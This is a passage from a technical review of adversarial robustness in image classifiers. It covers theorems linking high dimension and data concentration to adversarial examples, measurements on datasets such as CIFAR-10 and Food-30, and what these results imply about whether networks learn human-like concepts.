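Pal and colleagues reverse the direction of the earlier theorems by assuming that some robust classifier exists and asking what this implies about the data. Their inputs are points in a ball of radius 1, and none lies near its surface. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if at most a fraction δ of inputs are misclassified when an attacker can move each one by an l2 distance of up to ε.

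A class is **localised**, with constants C, ε and δ, if some set contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has volume at most C · exp(−nε).

**Theorem.** If an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists, then at least one class is localised with the same ε and δ, and with C equal to the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

**Proof sketch.**

1. The share δ is a weighted average over the classes, so for at least one class the attacker succeeds on a share of at most δ. Let A be the region with that class's label.
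2. Shrink A by keeping only the points whose whole ε-neighbourhood lies inside A. The attacker fails on exactly these points, so the shrunken set holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits the volume of the shrunken set. If we add a ball of radius ε around each of its points, we stay inside A. The inequality then implies that the n-th root of A's volume is at least the n-th root of the shrunken set's volume plus ε times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume.
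4. A lies inside the unit ball, so its volume is no greater than the ball's. It follows that the shrunken set has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A, which is at most exp(−nε) times that volume.

In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the shrunken set has at most about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of A's volume, yet nearly the whole class has to fit inside it. If the K classes are equally common, the same holds for each, with Kδ in place of δ.

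The constant C matters because the unit ball has a volume of only about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶ in 3,072 dimensions, so with C = 1 every distribution in it would count as localised. The theorem is informative because it compares the class with the region that carries its label, and its conclusion is weak when that region is very large. For example, if 95% of the pictures are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them, and the dogs can be spread over most of the ball.

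Pal and colleagues apply the theorem to human vision. People classify natural images robustly, so natural images are probably localised, and the earlier impossibility results do not apply to them. They also note that people make some mistakes, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6, but that small changes rarely mislead them. Someone who doubts that people are robust can reject this inference, so measurements that do not depend on human labels would help.

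### Localised classes that lie apart

Localisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, where even an ordinary classifier could not tell them apart. A sufficient condition also needs separation. Suppose each class k has a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's set. Pal and colleagues prove that an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier then exists. It gives label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except where the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap. The proof relies on separation, not on the volumes of the sets, and localisation follows from separation by the theorem above.

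Their example has two classes in the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Class 1 is spread evenly over a thin slab around the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and class 2 over a slab around the plane where the second coordinate is zero. Each slab has thickness e^−α. A point of class 1 is at risk only if its second coordinate is also close to zero, because the slabs cross there. The classifier described above therefore fails under attack on a share of at most

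e^−α/2 + 2ε

of the points. With α = 10 and ε = 0.01 this is about 2%, whether the cube has 500 dimensions or 5 million.

The paper presents this as a case of data near low-dimensional subspaces, but each plane has n − 1 dimensions, only one fewer than the cube. The formula for the decay rate of a slab's volume, α/n − 1, is positive only if α is greater than n, so the slabs would have to become exponentially thinner as dimensions are added. The robustness comes from the small overlap, not from this thinning.

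Subspaces with far fewer dimensions lie much further apart. If two random 100-dimensional subspaces pass through the origin of a 3,072-dimensional space, a typical point on one of them at distance 1 from the origin is about 0.98 from the other. A classifier that picks the nearer subspace will keep its answer for that point under any change smaller than about 0.49. The separation grows slightly if the surrounding space gains dimensions while the subspaces stay at 100. High dimension can therefore make robustness easier when the data occupy few of the available directions.

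The density bound can also be uninformative for a class that is not robust. In another of the paper's examples, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole of the sphere, with distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density at the pole is infinite, so the bound that applies to every classifier guarantees nothing. But if a classifier's boundary is at the edge of the polar class, half of that class lies within 0.05 of the boundary, so an attacker can push those points across it.

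Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data that lie near subspaces. It reconstructs a picture from a few training pictures and takes a majority vote of their labels. The label is guaranteed to stay the same within a certain region around the input. The classifier labelled about 97% of a sample of handwritten digits correctly. They acknowledge that real datasets may not lie near subspaces.

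### The volume of real image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localisation directly and to find out how it changes with the number of pixels when the content stays the same. They shrank high-resolution pictures from three datasets to several smaller sizes. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 artificial pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

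To estimate the volume of a class, they put its pictures in a box. A box with sides along the pixel axes would be nearly as large as the cube, since almost every pixel is sometimes dark and sometimes bright. They therefore used principal components, which are new axes ordered from the direction in which the pictures vary most to the direction in which they vary least. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness and very little in most patterns of fine detail, so many sides of this box are short. The decay rate is

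λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n,

which makes e^−λ the typical side length (the geometric mean). If λ stayed constant as n grew, the volume would shrink exponentially. The estimates rose instead.

| Dataset | Average class, 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 | Whole dataset, 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

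For the average Food-30 class, the typical side of the box fell from 0.44 to 0.10. A 96 × 96 pixel picture has 27,648 values, so the volume of that box is e to the power −2.27 × 27,648, or about 10^−27,000. The box contains all of the class's probability, so the class's average density there is about 10^27,000, and its maximum density is at least that high. Even pizza, the least localised of the 30 dishes, has a density of about 10^25,000.

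At these densities, the all-classifier bound guarantees nothing for changes as small as real attacks need. The attacks in the same study typically needed a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ per value or less. For a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ in images 96 pixels a side, the bound is informative only if the density is below about 62,000. At a density of 10^27,000, it is informative only if the typical change per value is at least about 0.85, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

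The estimate is rough. Food-30 has only 500 original pictures per class, too few to span 27,648 dimensions, so a box around them is flat in most directions and has no volume. The researchers therefore made 60 altered copies of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. Other photographs of pizza may well fall outside the box.

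The number of samples also biases the trend. There were about 30,000 pictures per class at every resolution, while the number of dimensions rose from 3,072 to 27,648. When there are nearly as many dimensions as samples, the principal components include directions in which the sample happens to vary too little. For independent samples with bell-curve variation, this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels a side but only 0.03 at 32. The samples here are altered copies of the same 500 pictures, so they are far from independent and the real bias may be larger. But a box also includes many corners that contain no pictures of the class, which makes λ too low. For pure static, the method would give a box with sides longer than 2 and a negative λ.

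None of this makes the bound informative at a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴. That would require the true λ at 96 pixels a side to be below about 0.0004, and the estimate is 2.27. The increase with resolution is less certain than the conclusion that the classes are localised, although one would expect an increase because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

The last column of the table is a reason for caution about robustness. Of the 2.27 for an average Food-30 class, 1.86 is common to the whole dataset. Most of the localisation therefore comes from the images being photographs of food, and it does not separate pizza from macarons. The authors consider the separation of real image classes generally intractable to assess.

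### Thickening a thin class with noise

Shafahi and colleagues proposed adding random noise before applying their theorem to classes so thin that their density is infinite. The noise changes each pixel value by a uniformly random amount of up to ε₁, and an attacker then looks for a further change of size ε₂ to the noisy picture. They point out that some practical attacks also begin with a small random step off the data surface.

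The step is mathematically sound, but realistic noise provides far too little volume. The noise is spread evenly over a small cube with sides of 2ε₁, so in general we know only that the density of the noisy class is at most (1/(2ε₁))ⁿ. For noise of up to 8/255, a common limit in experiments, this bound is about 16ⁿ. The theorem then guarantees adversarial examples only when ε₂ reaches about 0.94 × √n, while the greatest distance in the whole unit cube is √n.

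A guarantee for a typical change of 0.1 per value would require an ε₁ of about 0.48. Noise at that level covers almost the full range from black to white and practically erases the original picture.

The true density could be lower than this ceiling because the pictures within a class also differ from each other, but this makes little difference if they vary in few directions. Suppose a class of small colour pictures, with 3,072 values each, varies in 100 directions, and this variation lowers the density by a factor of ten in each direction. The ceiling for noise of 8/255 is about 10^3,700, and the variation lowers it only to about 10^3,600.

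Noise is more useful when combined with a measured error rate, as in Ford and colleagues' experiments, but that version of the argument applies only to classifiers that make errors on noisy images. Thickening was supposed to extend the theorem that covers every classifier, including a perfect one, but it does not do so for natural images.

### How far apart the classes lie

Separation is easier to check in a finite collection than in a distribution. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the max-norm distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, covers only some of ImageNet's classes.

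| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The training figure for SVHN leaves out three of its 73,257 pictures, which were two duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. With these exceptions, the distances are at least three times the usual attack size.

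The paper also proves that separation is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. If any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give every point the label of the class nearest to it. An input that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label does not change. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle on these datasets, and that existing training methods cause the shortfall.

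The proof requires the distance between complete classes, which include every picture that could occur, but the measurements cover only the pictures in each collection. The authors acknowledge this and add that pictures of different classes that lie very close together must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

Even that is weak evidence about the distribution's shape, because points in high-dimensional spaces are nearly always far apart. In a set of 50,000 randomly labelled images of pure static in CIFAR-10 format, the closest pair would still differ by about 0.9 in the max norm and about 21 in l2 distance. This set would pass the separation test more easily than any of the real datasets, even though the l2 theorems hold for uniform static. Gilmer and colleagues found the same thing on their sphere, where random points were at least 1.25 apart and errors were only 0.18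 away.

So the distances in the table show that a robust rule can fit the pictures we have, but not that it would work on new ones. The same limitation applies to a calculation by Pal and colleagues, who derived a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 by treating the test pictures as the only pictures that exist.

### Directions that lead off the data

If images lie on a thin surface, most small changes to an image move it off that surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) base their account of adversarial examples on this observation in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They suppose that each class lies on a k-dimensional surface (a manifold) in a d-dimensional space. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. A robust classifier must be correct at every point within ε of the surface. Together these points form a tube, which has all d dimensions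 however small k is.

Training examples lie on the surface and may provide little information about the rest of the tube. Consider a linear classifier for inputs with 3,072 coordinates, where all but the first 100 are always zero in the data. The weights on the other 2,972 coordinates don't affect the output on any training example, so ordinary training leaves them at their random initial values. If these have a typical size of 0.02, an attacker who moves the unused coordinates by a total l2 distance of 1 can shift the output by about 1.1, so the classifier may be easy to fool even if it is right about every input on the surface.

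Dimension matters in this account for a different reason than in the isoperimetric theorems. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the sphere, among the data. The sphere had 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so its codimension was 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the opposite extreme, a classifier that makes no errors on the data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites later work in which David Stutz and colleagues combine the two. They treat errors on the surface as ordinary generalisation errors and typical adversarial examples as points off the surface.

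These off-surface failures are avoidable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points equally close to two class surfaces. A classifier that uses this axis as its boundary is correct throughout the tube if ε is smaller than the distance from the data to the axis. They also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is robust if the examples cover the surface densely enough. The number of examples needed depends on k, not d.

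The best boundary depends on how we measure distance. For the two spheres in 500 dimensions, the best boundary for l2 distance lies midway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary for the max norm comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in l2 distance. A network trained to resist max-norm changes can therefore resist them well and still be vulnerable to small l2 changes.

The experiments behind this account were small. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used artificial data and MNIST, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* notes that related papers also relied on synthetic data and small datasets. The account still suggests how extra dimensions could make networks more fragile when the data are localised. That possibility is relevant to the results of attacking networks at different resolutions.

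### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the assumptions of the theorems fail, then tested whether dimension matters in practice. They used pictures with 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and at each size they trained four kinds of network in four ways: without a defence, on adversarial examples, on compressed pictures and on denoised pictures. With three datasets, this made 192 networks. The attack changed a picture in small steps until the network made an error. The researchers recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to cause errors on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly.

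This distortion generally fell as resolution rose. On Food-30 it fell at every step for all 16 combinations of network and defence. The next table gives the result for the most robust combination at each resolution.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels a side | Mean squared change, 400 pixels a side | Reduction | Equivalent l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 15-fold | 2.9 → 4.6 |
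| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 6-fold | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000033 | 22-fold | 0.9 → 1.3 |

The total l2 distance went up because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so whether the networks became more fragile depends on the measure. If the large pictures were enlarged copies of the small ones, the limit on robustness, measured as mean squared change, would stay the same. If classes were spread evenly over the cube, a fixed l2 distance would be enough to fool a network at any picture size, and the mean squared change needed would fall 39-fold. The measured reductions in mean squared change lie between these cases. Per pixel, the networks for large pictures were clearly easier to fool, but by less than the theorems would predict for spread-out data.

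The researchers also made targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, and extended the all-classifier theorem to cover them. In the cube, reaching a label whose region fills a share V of the volume takes an extra l2 distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). For one of 30 equal regions, this is about 1.04 regardless of the number of pixels, so it becomes negligible compared with an attack whose l2 size grows with the size of the picture. The theorem again assumes a bounded density, which photographs do not have.

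In the experiments, an attack aimed at a chosen label needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, or 1.5 to 2 times the l2 distance. The most difficult label needed 3 to 6.5 times the mean squared change. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the average factor for mean squared change fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30. On ResynthDB it rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9, which the authors attribute to numerical error in measuring such tiny changes. The attack was not practically impossible for any pair of original and target class. A network's region for "pizza" is thus fairly close to nearly every picture of every other dish.

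Dimension is therefore correlated with fragility in real networks, although the theorem meant to explain this does not apply to them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real image data or some property of deep networks.

Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because a larger version of a photograph has more fine detail as well as more pixels, and a network may learn to rely on that detail. Some of the networks used CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, and resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. The encoder therefore received the same number of values at every resolution, yet on Food-30 the distortion needed to fool the undefended version fell by a factor of 6.5 as resolution rose. The size of the network's input cannot account for that drop, so the extra detail in the pictures,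 or the attacker's greater freedom to alter it, must have played some part.

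## How much of the measured vulnerability concentration accounts for

The density bounds guarantee nothing for photographs at realistic perturbation sizes. Real pictures could still be somewhat concentrated, which would make part of the vulnerability measured in networks unavoidable. The size of that part depends on h, which is defined for an error rate α and a perturbation size ε. Among all sets of pictures with probability at least α, h is the smallest probability that a set's ε-expansion (every picture within ε of the set) can have. It is therefore the smallest share of pictures that can lie within ε of an error when a classifier's error rate is at least α. If h is barely above α, concentration accounts for almost none of the adversarial examples.

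### Searching for sets that grow slowly

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, proposed estimating h by searching for a set that contains a share α of the sample pictures and has as few others as possible within ε of it. A classifier could disagree with people on every picture in such a set and agree with them on all others. If the set holds 5% of pictures and another 13% are within ε of it, this classifier has an error rate of 5%, and 18% of pictures are either misclassified or within ε of an error. Concentration therefore cannot force that figure above 18%, and a better search can only lower the estimate.

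It may not be possible to train this classifier. Building it would require knowing the human label of every picture and deliberately misclassifying some of them.

The search has to stay within a simple family of sets, or its result will not carry over from the sample to new pictures. Suppose we have 10,000 sample pictures, pick any 500 of them and draw a tiny ball around each. Sample pictures are mostly far apart, so expanding the balls by a small ε takes in hardly any others, and the set seems hardly to grow. But hardly any new pictures would fall inside the original balls, so the set's true probability is close to zero instead of 5%, and its slow growth is not evidence of how sets with a true probability of 5% grow. The expanded sets must also be simple, because otherwise they could contain a much larger share of new pictures than of sample pictures.

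The usual measure of a family's simplicity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that sets in the family can split into two groups in every possible way. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* used unions of T balls for l2 distance and, for the max norm, everything outside a union of T boxes. Its estimate converges to the true h if T and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates. The proof of this assumes that the computer finds the best set in the family, which the paper's search method could not guarantee.

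For CIFAR-10, with an error rate of about 5% and a max-norm limit of 8/255, the best set found in 2019 expanded to 18.1% of pictures. A network that Yair Carmon and colleagues published the same year failed on 40.5% of pictures under attacks of this size and on 10.3% without any attack. For MNIST, with an error rate of about 1% and a limit of 0.4, the best set expanded to 9.9% of digits. The provably robust network that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2020 failed on at most 13% at that limit. On these figures, concentration leaves more than half of the CIFAR-10 failures unexplained but might explain most of the MNIST failures.

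### Half-spaces

The 2019 estimates were far too high. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tested the 2019 search on artificial data for which h is known exactly. Each point had 784 independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1, the error rate was 5%, and ε was 1 in the max norm. The true h is 25.95%, but the search gave 89.75%.

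Prescott and colleagues searched only half-spaces and got 26.37% on the same data. A half-space is the set of all pictures for which a weighted sum of the pixel values is at most some threshold. An attacker who can change each value by ε can lower the sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The expansion is another half-space with its threshold raised by that amount, so a computer can count the pictures in it exactly. A half-space grows slowly if pictures differ widely in the weighted sum and an attacker can shift the sum only a little.

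Average brightness is a simple case, since it weights all 3,072 values equally. Suppose the average brightness of small colour pictures follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.12, and the set to be expanded is the darkest 5%. A max-norm change of 8/255 can lower average brightness by at most 0.031, so the expanded set contains about 8.3% of pictures. An l2 change of 0.5, another common limit for CIFAR-10, can lower it by at most 0.009, which gives 5.8%.

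If the images were static, with each pixel drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.25, average brightness would hardly vary from image to image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, an l2 expansion of 0.5 would enlarge every set containing 5% of the images to at least 64%. This guarantee doesn't hold for photographs because their pixels brighten and darken together, which spreads the images widely in at least one direction.

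To find good weights, Prescott and colleagues took the principal components of the pictures and raised the weights in each component to various powers. High powers put most of the weight on a few pixels, which limits what a max-norm attacker can do. They used half of the pictures for the search and the other half for the final count.

| Dataset | Approximate error rate | Max-norm limit | Expansion, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) | Expansion, Prescott and colleagues (2021) |
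|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

The half-space used for CIFAR-10 contained 5.2% of the test pictures before expansion and 6.3% after. At this error rate and perturbation size, concentration can therefore force only about one more picture in a hundred to lie near an error.

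One slow-growing half-space is enough to show that h is low, and a count on 30,000 unused pictures measures its growth to within a few tenths of a percentage point. The method's theoretical guarantee requires far more data because it covers every half-space at once. For an accuracy of one percentage point in 3,072 dimensions, it requires about 250 million pictures, up to a constant factor, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000.

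Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that all such estimates come from low-resolution pictures. This objection has limited force, because a photograph's average brightness stays about the same when its resolution rises. A limit on the change per pixel, or on the mean squared change, allows the same shift in average brightness at any resolution, so the set of the darkest 5% of photographs should expand about as slowly at high resolution as at low resolution.

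### Errors on pictures that people find ambiguous

No training method would produce a classifier that mislabels exactly the darkest pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, think the search should exclude such classifiers. They give an example with two bell-curve clusters, one per class. The slowest-growing set is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. A real classifier would classify those points most easily and make its mistakes between the clusters.

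They therefore required the errors to fall where human labels are uncertain. For a single picture, label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who choose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people say "cat", 8% say "dog" and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.18. An uncertainty of 1 means the official label ties with another for first place, and 2 means everyone considers the picture mislabelled. The shares of people choosing each label come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of many people's answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. More than 80% of these pictures have an uncertainty below 0.1.

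The pictures that the most robust networks of the time got wrong had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans searched only for sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers that misclassify at least 8% of unaltered pictures, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to about 82%. The best trained network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

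The 82% estimate supports the geometric reply better than the half-space result does, but it is not a proven upper bound. It again comes from the best set that a heuristic search found, and a better search could raise it, as half-spaces raised the 2019 estimates. The threshold also comes from the errors of existing networks, so the drop from 90% to 82% reflects where those networks go wrong, which depends on their training as much as on the space of pictures.

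Ambiguity does not account for most failures either. An average uncertainty of 0.2 corresponds to nine people in ten agreeing on a picture's official label and the tenth choosing something else. When Zhang and Evans let Carmon's network decline to answer on the 2% of pictures with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Fewer than 20% of test pictures have an uncertainty of 0.1 or more, so even if the network failed on all of these, it must also have failed on clear pictures making up at least another 20% of the test set.

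### Pictures that an attacker can make identical

All these estimates start from an error rate above zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a bound without this assumption. If two pictures from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. Any classifier must give a single answer there, so it gets at most one of the two right.

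To turn this into a bound for a whole collection, we pair off as many pictures as possible in this way, using each only once. With 2,000 pictures per class and 400 such pairs, every classifier makes at least 400 errors under attack on 4,000 pictures, or 10%. Optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, extends the argument to distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that for two equally common classes, some classifier achieves the bound. The bound uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it can apply to a perfect classifier too.

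High dimension can make this bound severe. Suppose two classes have independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the means are +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other in each of 3,072 coordinates. The best classifier adds up the coordinates and misclassifies about 0.3% of inputs. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.05 can make the two distributions identical, which raises the error rate to 50%. If the classes differed in only one coordinate, with means of ±2.77, the same attack would barely change the error rate. No classifier can withstand the attack in the first case, but it also removes the evidence for the right answer, so no observer could recover the class from the altered input. People can still recognize the altered panda image as a panda.

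Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (where these classes are normally cats and horses), using 2,000 training pictures from each class. For the max norm, the bound is zero over nearly the whole range of ε that anyone studies. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it stays at or near zero until ε reaches 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey. On CIFAR-10, it rises above zero only after 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

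The bound is more informative for l2 distance. Robustly trained networks fell short of it by a margin that grew with ε, especially on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 failed beyond an ε of 1.5, even though reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would take a much larger change on that dataset than on the other two.

A low bound from 4,000 pictures is weak evidence about the full distribution, where the bound is probably higher. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured have the same limitation. The published calculation also covers only two classes at a time, with the extension to more classes left for future work. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends this approach with formulas for the lowest error rate any classifier can reach under attack and bounds that use the geometry of each class.

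### Trained networks and people on the same attacked pictures

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The scores are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, about three points above the previous record, set in 2023. The network labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly.

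| Year | CIFAR-10, max-norm limit 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon's network | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Best network cited by Zhang and Evans | 66% |
| 2024 | Network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% |
| 2021 | Estimated limit at 8% error, with label uncertainty | about 82% |
| 2021 | Estimated limit at 8% error, without labels | about 90% |
| 2021 | Estimated limit at 5% error, half-spaces | 93.7% |

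The 2024 network misclassified 26.3% of pictures under attack and 6.3% without one, so the attack raised its error rate by 20 percentage points. If half-spaces grow as slowly at an error rate of 6.3% as they did at 5%, concentration can make a little over one of those points unavoidable.

Some of the others are not really the network's mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. The three people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 44%. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid ones, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had drawn in something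 that looked like another class. Attacks on an ordinary network seldom do this, but an attack often can't fool a robust network without changing what the picture appears to show.

If people would have been right on every picture the network classified correctly, their average score on all 10,000 attacked pictures is 90.46%. This figure does not measure human robustness, though it is often compared with the network's 73.71%. The attacks targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might lower their score. The human sample was also very small, consisting of three researchers who knew the purpose of the test.

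Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. The attack lowers the network's accuracy by 20 points. Even if it caused all 727 invalid cases, more than 11 of those points remain after we subtract those cases and the errors that concentration could force. The remaining points represent over a thousand pictures that the network gets wrong but people can still identify.

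No known limit makes the observed failures on CIFAR-10 unavoidable, so a defender of the geometric reply cannot treat them as a necessary result of high dimension. But this does not show that the network has learned the wrong concept. Proving that a better classifier exists does not show that anyone could find it, and finite data, limited computation or reliance on the wrong features could each explain why the trained network falls short of it.

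The same study has some evidence on the first two. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Larger networks, more pictures and better pictures all helped. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the human figure. The researchers take the agreement as a sign that invalid pictures cause the plateau, though an extrapolation this long, from one family of networks on one dataset, could easily be off by several points. By their estimate, reaching the human figure with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic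 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

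## What adversarial examples still say about learned concepts

Premise 3 of the geometric reply is that adversarial examples are equally likely whether or not a network's concepts match human ones, so finding them is not evidence either way. Testing this requires two definite hypotheses. The agreement hypothesis is that a network sorts pictures by properties people also use and fails only because it has learned them imprecisely. The divergence hypothesis is that it relies heavily on properties people do not use. Both are compatible with high accuracy on ordinary pictures, and neither requires a network to match people on every possible input, which no trained network does.

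### How far an observation can move the odds

The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and the probability of finding adversarial examples is 0.95 if the model's concepts agree with human ones and 0.99 if they diverge. Finding them multiplies the odds of divergence by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises its probability from 50% to 51%. If a second observation is five times as likely under divergence as under agreement, given the first, the odds rise to 5.2 to one and the probability to 84%.

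The figures are only illustrative. The second observation might be that the same attack fools other networks, or that another network can learn from the altered pictures.

The reply can remove a reason to believe that learned concepts diverge from human ones, but it cannot supply a reason to believe that they agree. The question would stay open even if no observation favoured divergence, just as a smoke alarm that sounds all day is no evidence either way about a fire. Someone whose confidence in divergence rose from 50% to 80% because of adversarial examples alone should go back to 50%, but someone who thinks divergence likely on other grounds can go on thinking so.

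Finding a network without adversarial examples would have been more informative. On the same figures, the probability that a network has none is 0.05 if its concepts agree with human ones and 0.01 if they diverge, so such a finding would favour agreement by five to one.

The value of 0.95 needs a justification. Theorems about spread-out data do not provide one for photographs, because the known limits would still allow a classifier to avoid most of the failures on CIFAR-10. A defender can look for a justification in the networks instead.

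### Fragile networks with no strange features

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that networks with random weights, which have not learned anything yet, already have adversarial examples. Take a network that answers yes or no according to the sign of its output, and fix any input, such as a photograph. Suppose that the first layer has random weights and reads all d input values at once, and that the network's activation functions are odd, which means that reversing the sign of their input only reverses the sign of their output. With probability at least

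1 − 2 · exp(−τ²/32)

over the random weights, either the output is exactly zero or a change of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the picture's l2 norm reverses the answer. For 150,528 values and a probability of 99%, this is about 3.4% of the norm. For a uniformly mid-grey picture it is an l2 distance of 6.5, or about four steps out of 255 in every value.

The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to rotations instead of pictures. The random weights have no preferred direction, so the network treats the chosen picture as it would treat a randomly rotated copy. Because the activations are odd, half of all rotated copies get one answer and half get the other. Rotations in many dimensions show concentration of measure, so nearly every rotated copy is close to one with the opposite answer. This version of the geometric argument avoids the objection that photographs fill too little of the cube, because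 all the randomness comes from the weights and the distribution of photographs doesn't matter.

The theorem has other limits. In the convolutional version, where the first layer slides across the picture, d counts only the values at one position, which is three for a colour picture. The formula would then allow changes larger than the picture itself. A second theorem covers the more common ReLU activation, but only for networks of fixed depth with enough channels, and its guarantee is asymptotic. Most importantly, both theorems concern networks before training. The random weights in the first layer must be independent of the later layers, and training only the later layers is enough to break this condition.

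An untrained network has no concept of a cat, so a strange concept of a cat can't explain its fragility. If training leaves some of this random sensitivity in place, a network could learn the properties humans use and still be fragile, though this mechanism has not been demonstrated.

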